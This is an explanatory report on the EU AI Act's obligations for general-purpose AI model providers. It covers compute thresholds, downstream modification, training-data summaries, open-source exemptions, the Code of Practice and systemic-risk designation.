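# General-purpose AI model obligations in the EU AI Act and systemic-risk designation

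## Which models and which companies the rules cover

Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), published in July 2024, sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models. These models, such as OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models, can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the suppliers.

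The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. It sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk. In the Act, a system is a working application such as a chatbot. A model is the trained component inside it, and needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A model that other companies can use for many purposes has no obvious place in a scheme that sorts systems by risk. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Council and the Parliament added a chapter for models, which the law regulates by capability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives more specific reasons for regulating models: companies that build on a model need to know its limits to meet their own duties, training data often includes copyright-protected material, and some models may pose risks to the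 EU market as a whole.

The chapter sets two tiers of obligations. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with lighter requirements for open-source releases. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and misuse.

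These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the European Parliament's updated timeline still shows Chapter V applying from August 2025 and enforcement starting in August 2026.

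Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, and it has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls them a de facto standard for compliance, which seems right.

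### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Developers cannot easily check a model against this definition, so the Commission added a numerical test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including computer code and speech), or images or video from text. FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up a training run.

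The use of computation ("compute") as the measure goes back to recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. It treats a model as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and has learned from "a large amount of data". The recital does not define "large". Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so one compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for each, and a developer can calculate it without testing the model. In the European Commission's consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (April 2025), the AI Office considered benchmarks as an alternative but judged them too immature.

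The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy. It chose a threshold of 10^23 FLOP because that is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a lot of data. Yet its list of reference models includes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and one with 600 million parameters that exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

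The test is therefore only indicative. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both conditions because it produces text and exceeds the compute threshold tenfold. It still falls outside the chapter if transcription is all it can do competently. The Commission treats a music generator that sings lyrics the same way. Models for playing chess or forecasting the weather, also trained with 10^24 FLOP, do not meet the test because they generate no language and no images or video from text, and they are also too narrow to qualify.

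A model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks. The final guidelines give no example. The draft's example was a speech model that produced neither text nor images but had benchmark results similar to those of general-purpose text models. The final test would cover most such models because it counts speech as language.

Some researchers would rather measure generality directly than use training compute as a proxy. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, coordinated a pool of outside experts whose work informed the guidelines, and it published six of their studies in October 2025. One proposal in this line of work, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, scores a model in four cognitive domains, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, and combines the scores into one measure. This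 approach is closer to the definition in Article 3(63), but it takes more work and can only be done once the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts. The Commission has left open the option of using benchmarks later.

### Estimating training compute

Providers may estimate compute by any method, so long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. The guidelines describe two. The first starts from the hardware:

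C = N × L × H × U

C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieved. The Commission applies the formula to an image generator whose documentation reports 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. N × L is 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, C is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23. The estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the difference is well within the permitted error.

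The second method starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The 6 counts about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work backwards and correct the parameters during training. The approximation suits large dense transformers, language models that use every parameter to process every token. For the 3.8-billion-parameter model above, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, it gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

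Training a hypothetical text model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 63 times the threshold, so its developer would struggle to argue that Chapter V does not apply. It is still below 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier. The run would take about 3.5 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or 5,000 chips for a month, according to the hardware formula and the peak speed and utilisation that the Commission assumes for those chips.

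### Who the provider is, and when a model is on the market

The duties fall on the provider, which is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. If a company commissions a model from a contractor and releases it, the company is the provider. A developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository remains the provider. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission wants to look at each case. The duties apply wherever the provider is located, but a provider outside the EU must generally appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there.

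Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A provider can do this by offering the model as a public download or through an application programming interface (API), where customers send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. A company that never offers its model separately, but builds it into its own chatbot or phone app, has also placed the model on the market and must meet the obligations for models as well as any for the application. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which act on their surroundings as well as answer questions. The European Commission expects that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model and be an AI system, so both sets of rules would apply.

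A developer can be a provider under the rules even if it supplies its model only outside the EU. Suppose a developer in the United States licenses a model to a software firm in Canada, and the firm sells a product containing it in France. The model enters the EU market with the product, and the American developer is its provider, although it never dealt with anyone in the EU. The developer can avoid this by excluding EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. The Canadian firm then becomes the provider. It would owe documentation on the training of a model it did not train, and the developer might see no reason to help.

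Purely internal use also counts as placing a model on the market when the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU. On this reading, an insurer that trained its own large language model and used it only in-house to decide claims would have placed it on the market.

Recital 97 exempts other internal use, but it also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. It is unclear how far that reaches. The guidelines' list of examples does not settle whether a developer's most advanced model is on the market if the developer keeps it for its own research. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, also finds that the guidelines contain no significant explanation of how the duties apply during development, before release, although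 the AI Office was to clarify this.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data, instead of training one from scratch. According to recital 97, this can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when, or who is then responsible, as Orrick noted in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission considers such a company, called a downstream modifier, a provider only if its changes make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is again compute, specifically whether the modification used more than one third of the compute that went into the original model.

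For the 70-billion-parameter model, one third of 6.3 × 10^24 is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/500 of that threshold. The parameter count is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so a company that retrains the whole model crosses the threshold only if it uses more than a third as much data as the original developer did, which here means more than 5 trillion tokens. This is consistent with the European Commission's expectation that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

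The Commission chose a relative threshold because model size cancels out. Fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers differently depending on the size of the model they modified.

When a modification crosses the threshold, the modifier's documentation need only describe the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data it added. But if a company makes such a modification to a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the full duties for models with systemic risk.

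The April draft would have caught far more companies. It set fixed thresholds, and the fine-tune of 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP would have exceeded the lower one. (Orrick's comparison describes the threshold for modifiers as unchanged, which is a mistake.)

| | Draft, April 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a general-purpose AI model | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Effect of meeting the test | Rebuttable presumption | Indicative criterion |
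| Outputs that count | Text or images | Language, including speech; images or video from text |
| Threshold for modifiers | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP; about 3 × 10^24 if the original has systemic risk | One third of the original model's compute |
| Large modification by the original provider | Can create a separate model | Remains the same model |
| Tolerance in compute estimates | 5% | 30% |

The Commission raised the general threshold tenfold because several of the smaller reference models in the draft came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover.

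The final guidelines dropped a useful rule from the draft. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 1.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. Under the draft, the modifier would have had the systemic-risk duties if it could reasonably know the original figure. Under the final guidelines, the indicator does not make the modifier a provider, because it added only a sixth of the original compute, and the original developer's model never reached 10^25. The Commission could still rely on the broader standard of "significant change", but the modifier would probably conclude that it has no obligations.

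A modifier needs to know how much compute went into the original model to do this arithmetic, but the original provider may not have disclosed it. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10^25 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. These fallback values are far stricter. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold would drop from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which fine-tuning on about 80 billion tokens would reach. A modifier therefore has good reason to ask for the original compute figure, or the token count, before it starts.

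An older model keeps its August 2027 deadline when its original provider updates it, because the updates count as part of the same model. Clifford Chance (2025) concludes that if a third party significantly changes such a model, the rules seem to apply to that party from 2 August 2025, but expects questions about how this will work in practice.

It can also be unclear whether a company has modified the model. A company can change how a product behaves by adding a filter or a new interface, without retraining anything. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed definitions in academic papers and in more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between model and system ambiguous enough to make duties hard to assign. They propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model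 plus everything around it. Under that definition, adding a filter would not modify the model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it can be unclear who has modified it, because the customer supplies the data but the original provider may keep the parameters on its own servers. The Commission suggests that control over the parameters may decide this.

The weakness of the one-third rule is that it measures the compute used to modify a model, when the legal standard concerns the modification's effect.

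A short fine-tune that removes a model's refusals of dangerous requests needs very little compute and may change its risk considerably. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another Joint Research Centre study, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss comparing the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, with compute and data as proxies. The Commission bases the one-third figure on an expectation that this much extra training will change a model significantly, and describes the rule as forward-looking and open to change.

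The European Commission has not changed its guidelines so far, and its publication page still carries the version of 18 July 2025. The AI Office has since published answers to common questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, these answers say that the duties of anyone who modifies a model depend on the level of modification and on operational control over the resulting system.

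## What every provider must document and publish

Article 53(1) lists four duties: technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Only the summary has to be public, so most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from it.

### Documentation for authorities and downstream providers

Annex XI sets the minimum content of the technical documentation. The provider describes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, and licence. It also explains how it developed the model, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from and how it filtered them, and reports the training compute in FLOP and the actual or estimated energy use. Providers must keep this documentation up to date but submit it only when the AI Office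 or a national authority requests it. Signatories of the Code of Practice, the voluntary code of July 2025, can use a standard form for the documentation, and they commit to keeping old versions for ten years after the model's release.

Downstream providers, which build the model into their own AI systems, get a shorter set of information under Annex XII. It should let them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own duties under the Act. It covers the model's tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, parameter count, maximum input size and technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. Model providers may withhold trade secrets. Under the Code, they publish contact details for requests and normally answer within 14 days.

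Annex XII includes neither the training compute nor the amount of training data, the figures a modifier needs to apply the one-third rule. The authorities can get both under Annex XI, but the modifier has to ask the original provider, which can refuse.

This documentation is confidential, so nobody outside the authorities can judge its quality. Voluntary documentation gives little reason for optimism. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the usual short description of a model and its limits.

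### The copyright policy

Training a model usually involves copying protected works into a dataset (Verfassungsblog, 2025), and copying without a licence is generally illegal unless an exception applies. For commercial developers in the EU, the relevant exception is Article 4 of the copyright directive (Directive 2019/790). It permits copying for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. The developer must have lawful access to the work. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", which for online content can mean a machine-readable notice.

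The most common notice is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that particular crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not visit. A newspaper can use it to allow a search engine's crawler and exclude one that collects training data.

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for detecting and respecting copyright holders' reservations of rights with state-of-the-art technology. According to recital 106, this requirement applies wherever the training took place, so that developers cannot gain an advantage by training under looser copyright rules abroad. The policy can stay internal, though the Code encourages signatories to publish a summary. Signatories also commit to keeping the policy up to date and making named people responsible for it.

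To meet this duty, signatories to the Code's copyright chapter commit to specific measures. Their crawlers do not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers, and they skip websites that courts or public authorities in the EU have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. The crawlers also follow robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable signals, and signatories publish information about them. To limit infringing output, signatories add technical safeguards and prohibit infringing uses in their terms. They also name a contact for rightsholders and handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. The Code sets no deadline for this, and signatories may reject clearly unfounded complaints.

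One weakness of robots.txt is that only the website's operator controls it. A photographer whose pictures appear on a client's site cannot edit the client's file. A site owner who wants to block only AI crawlers also needs to know their names, and some providers do not disclose them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026), from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, singled out Mistral for this omission.

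The EU Court of Justice has not yet issued a ruling that changes what the policy must do. In its first case on generative AI, the pending *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher claims that Google used its news articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court independently, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He considers that the text-and-data-mining exception generally covers the training of language models, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His view favours developers but does not bind the judges. He also advised them not to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. In the introduction to *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he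 warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional. The judgment may therefore not settle whether the exception covers training.

If the Court followed Szpunar on training, providers might have to look beyond robots.txt. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid reservation, but thinks a sentence in a website's terms of use could also suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Language models make that condition easier to meet every year. Szpunar would also rule out obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries. The technology industry is wary of new requirements. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, argues that the European Commission should support international standards instead of mandating particular opt-out mechanisms, which he considers ineffective and costly.

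### The public summary of training content

Providers must write the summary using a fixed template that the European Commission published on 24 July 2025. The table follows the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

| Part of the template | What the provider discloses | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider and EU representative; model versions and any model they build on; release date; types, size and languages of the data; latest collection date | Size in one of three bands per type of data |
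| Public datasets | Names and links of large datasets | Each dataset above 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
| Private datasets | Whether the provider licensed data from rightsholders; data from other third parties | Yes or no, and the type of data, for licences; names of other datasets only if publicly known |
| Crawled data | Names, purposes and behaviour of crawlers; collection period; kinds of websites; domain names | The top 10% of domains by amount of content; for small and medium-sized companies, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is fewer |
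| User data | Whether the provider trained on people's use of the model or of its other services | General description |
| Synthetic data | Whether AI models generated training data, and which ones | Names of models on the market; a general description of others |
| Other sources | Anything not covered above, such as data the provider digitised itself | General description |
| Data processing | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | General description, without trade secrets |

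The provider publishes the summary by the time it places the model on the market, on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If it keeps training the model on new data, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially change the summary's content.

Providers can keep much secret, including the exact size of each dataset, the proportions in which they mixed the datasets, the terms and partners of licensing deals, and most of the domains they crawled. The size bands are also wide. For text, they are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range.

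Even so, the bands can sometimes help a company that wants to modify a model. The summary for the hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would show "more than 10 trillion" tokens. With the parameter count from Annex XII, a modifier can calculate that training took at least 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The one-third threshold is therefore at least 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 40 times the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22. If the model were in the middle band, the same calculation would show only that training took at least 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is too low to be useful.

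The main objection to the template is that it is too coarse for the people it should serve. Open Future, a think tank, had proposed its own template with precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* credits the Commission with adopting much of that structure but criticizes it for replacing the figures with broad ranges. An author or small publisher wants to know whether a developer used a particular work. A list of the top 10% of domains will often not tell them, because large websites dominate any ranking by amount of content. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported soon after the template's publication that developers were unsure about the rule's scope.

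The defence of the template rests on recital 107, which calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and takes account of trade secrets. In a presentation to stakeholders, the AI Office (2025) added that the template should be simple and allow a narrative form. Developers compete partly on how they choose and mix their data, and a competitor could copy those choices if the summary described them precisely.

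This argument seems strong for the mixture but weak for domain names, because most of the crawled web is open to every competitor and a name on a list does not show how much weight the developer gave it. Rightsholders have few other ways to check whether a developer respected their opt-out. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar himself points them to the public summary for this purpose, but the summary will not help those whose sites are outside the top 10%.

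### What the published summaries contain

Providers were slow to comply with the duty to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began to apply, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies, and Mistral, had published only brief descriptions of their data that fell far short of the template.

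By January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five documents to assess. They divided the template into 242 questions, gave the important questions more weight, and scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient. "Transparency" measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measured whether people could find and understand it well enough to act on it. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%, but Microsoft had not labelled the document as a summary under the Act. It has until 2027 to publish one because it released the model before August 2025.

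These scores measure how well a provider filled in the template, which is not quite the same as how much it revealed. Bria AI, for example, scored 95% for usefulness, but its model was trained entirely on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The researchers also counted optional fields as mandatory, so a low score does not prove a breach. One person scored each document and a second checked the scores.

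The number of summaries grew quickly around the start of enforcement, from 39 in August 2026 to 80 by early December, according to the AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded, 15 got a B or better for transparency, most of them from small or publicly funded projects. Every summary it graded from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. The lab also listed 46 models that it believes need a summary and do not have one, 14 of them from Google. That count is preliminary and depends partly on whether related models are counted separately, because Google publishes some summaries for whole model families.

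In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires domain names. Most providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version. New versions appear regularly, so without knowing which one was used, nobody can check whether a given page was in the training data. Some wording was too vague to check, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from the model's documentation.

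The template explains some of this, but not a missing list of domains. If providers completed that field, rightsholders would learn far more than they do now, even with the 10% rule.

### Open-source models and providers outside the EU

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities or for downstream providers. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

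To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines specify which licence terms are allowed. The provider may require credit, or require that modified versions carry the same or a similar licence. It may also exclude uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. It loses the exemption if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate licence for some commercial uses.

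The model must also be free of charge. A provider loses the exemption if people can reach the model only through a paid hosting service, must buy support to use it, or must provide personal data in exchange for access that the provider uses for purposes other than security or compatibility. The provider may still sell optional services as long as the model remains freely available without them.

Meta's Llama 4 Community License, from April 2025, shows how strict the open-source exemption is. It lets most people and businesses download, modify and redistribute the model for free. But any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 4 must request a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Only a handful of companies are that large, but the clause still restricts use based on user numbers. Llama 4 therefore does not qualify, and Meta owes the full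 documentation by the 2027 deadline for older models. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Hugging Face uses for its SmolLM3 model, has no such limit and qualifies.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Open-source providers are also exempt from appointing a representative, unless their model has systemic risk.

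### What signing the Code of Practice gives

A provider that signs the Code can follow its commitments to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

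Until a harmonised standard exists for these models, providers can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply, but the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law. Under the Act, only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators must assume a company complies unless they can show otherwise. Every provider, including signatories, must also publish a summary of its training content on the Commission's template.

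Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties and must show that they meet them in some other adequate way. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with the Code's. They also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

The European Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code in September 2026. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. Meta refused to sign in July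 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus that left the four duties in Article 53 unchanged but removed the Commission's power under Article 56 to give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act. The Commission had not used that power for this Code, which it had only assessed as adequate.

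So far, signing the Code of Practice has been a poor guide to whether a company publishes training summaries. As of December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found summaries from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, but none from four signatories (IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER and Almawave).

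## When a model counts as posing systemic risk, and the dispute over the threshold

Every provider must produce at least a copyright policy and a training summary. The heavier duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A systemic risk is one that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has significant effects on the EU market or society that can spread at scale. Recital 110 gives the example of models that make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

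A developer cannot easily tell whether its model matches the most advanced ones. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The Digital Omnibus did not change this threshold, which still appears in the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online version of the text as of 27 July 2026.

### What counts towards the threshold

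Under Recital 111, "cumulative" compute includes compute used for activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training (the large first run on general data), fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should as a rule count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The 10^23 test for ordinary general-purpose models covers only compute that directly updates the parameters.

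| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
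| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

The hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, which is well below the threshold. Suppose its developer uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 for post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. The total is then 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, 3% above the threshold.

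The rule on discarded samples can decide such a case. If the developer kept one synthetic sample in ten and counted only the samples it kept, the synthetic data would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP and the total would be 8.5 × 10^24. The Commission requires the developer to count the discarded samples too, because it had to generate the whole batch to find the best tenth.

Two of the exclusions look easy to exploit. On a literal reading, the developer could get back down to 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing its synthetic data. The AI Office might not accept this, because the Commission excludes public synthetic data on the grounds that developers may be unable to tell it from other public data, and a company that made the data itself can. The exclusion for distillation matters more. A developer could train a parent model with 10^26 FLOP and use it to teach a smaller one with 5 × 10^24. The smaller model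 would fall below the threshold however much of the parent's ability it acquired, although any private training text the parent generated for it would count.

The 30% error margin also applies here. An estimate of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP is acceptable if the provider believes the true figure lies between about 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.34 × 10^25. The margin does not move the threshold, so a provider whose best estimate is above 10^25 must notify the Commission. But it gives a provider close to the threshold some room to choose the method that produces the lower number. The Commission also wants the figure to two significant digits, so a provider with an estimate of 1.03 × 10^25 would report 1.0 × 10^25, and its model would appear to be exactly on the threshold.

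### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

Recital 112 assumes that providers can know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, because they reserve computing capacity well before a large training run. The Commission expects them to estimate cumulative compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The notification contains the estimate and the method used.

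A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must keep monitoring, even after release, because its own updates count as part of the same model. If the developer in the example had planned no synthetic data, its estimate would have been 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP and it would not have had to notify anyone. If it then decided to add the data halfway through training, the two-week notification period would start when it knew that the total would exceed 10^25 FLOP.

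The regulator learns little about risk from a notification this early, because there is no model to test. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, one of the Joint Research Centre's six outside studies, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed three notifications: three to four weeks before training, when training ends, and when the model is final.

A provider can use the notification to argue that its model does not belong in the class, but it must supply the evidence. The obvious argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the data curation and the tools the model will use. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The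 hypothetical model exceeds it by only 3%, which would strongly favor the provider on that second factor.

Article 52 also lets a provider concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for this argument, because a model that needs them still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The Commission gives no example of an argument it would accept.

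The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a provider that ignored them in the meantime would have been in breach. Before a rejection, the provider can see a draft of the decision, respond to it and consult the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

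### Designation

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold under the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. A recital reproduced in *Chapter V*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition of the Act, lists examples of the criteria: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The Commission weighs these together, so a model with modest training compute could qualify because very many people use it.

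The duties of a designated provider start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider failed to notify the Commission. In that case, the duties apply retroactively from when the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine.

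Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. *Article 52*, the Commission's online page for the provision, names no model and links to no list, so it does not show whether the Commission has designated any.

### Compute as a first filter

The dispute over compute thresholds predates the duties. In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker called the thresholds shortsighted because they rely on a stable relationship between training compute and capability. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them that year, and Heim later joined Erben's study.

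Erben and colleagues give practical reasons for using a compute threshold. A developer can estimate compute before training, outsiders can in principle check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and compute rises with cost, so a threshold places the duties on the best-funded companies. Compute also tracks performance to some extent. In data they cite on 231 language models, larger training runs generally produced models that predicted text better. They would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models for the regulator to examine more closely. They do not think it can track a fixed level of capability over time.

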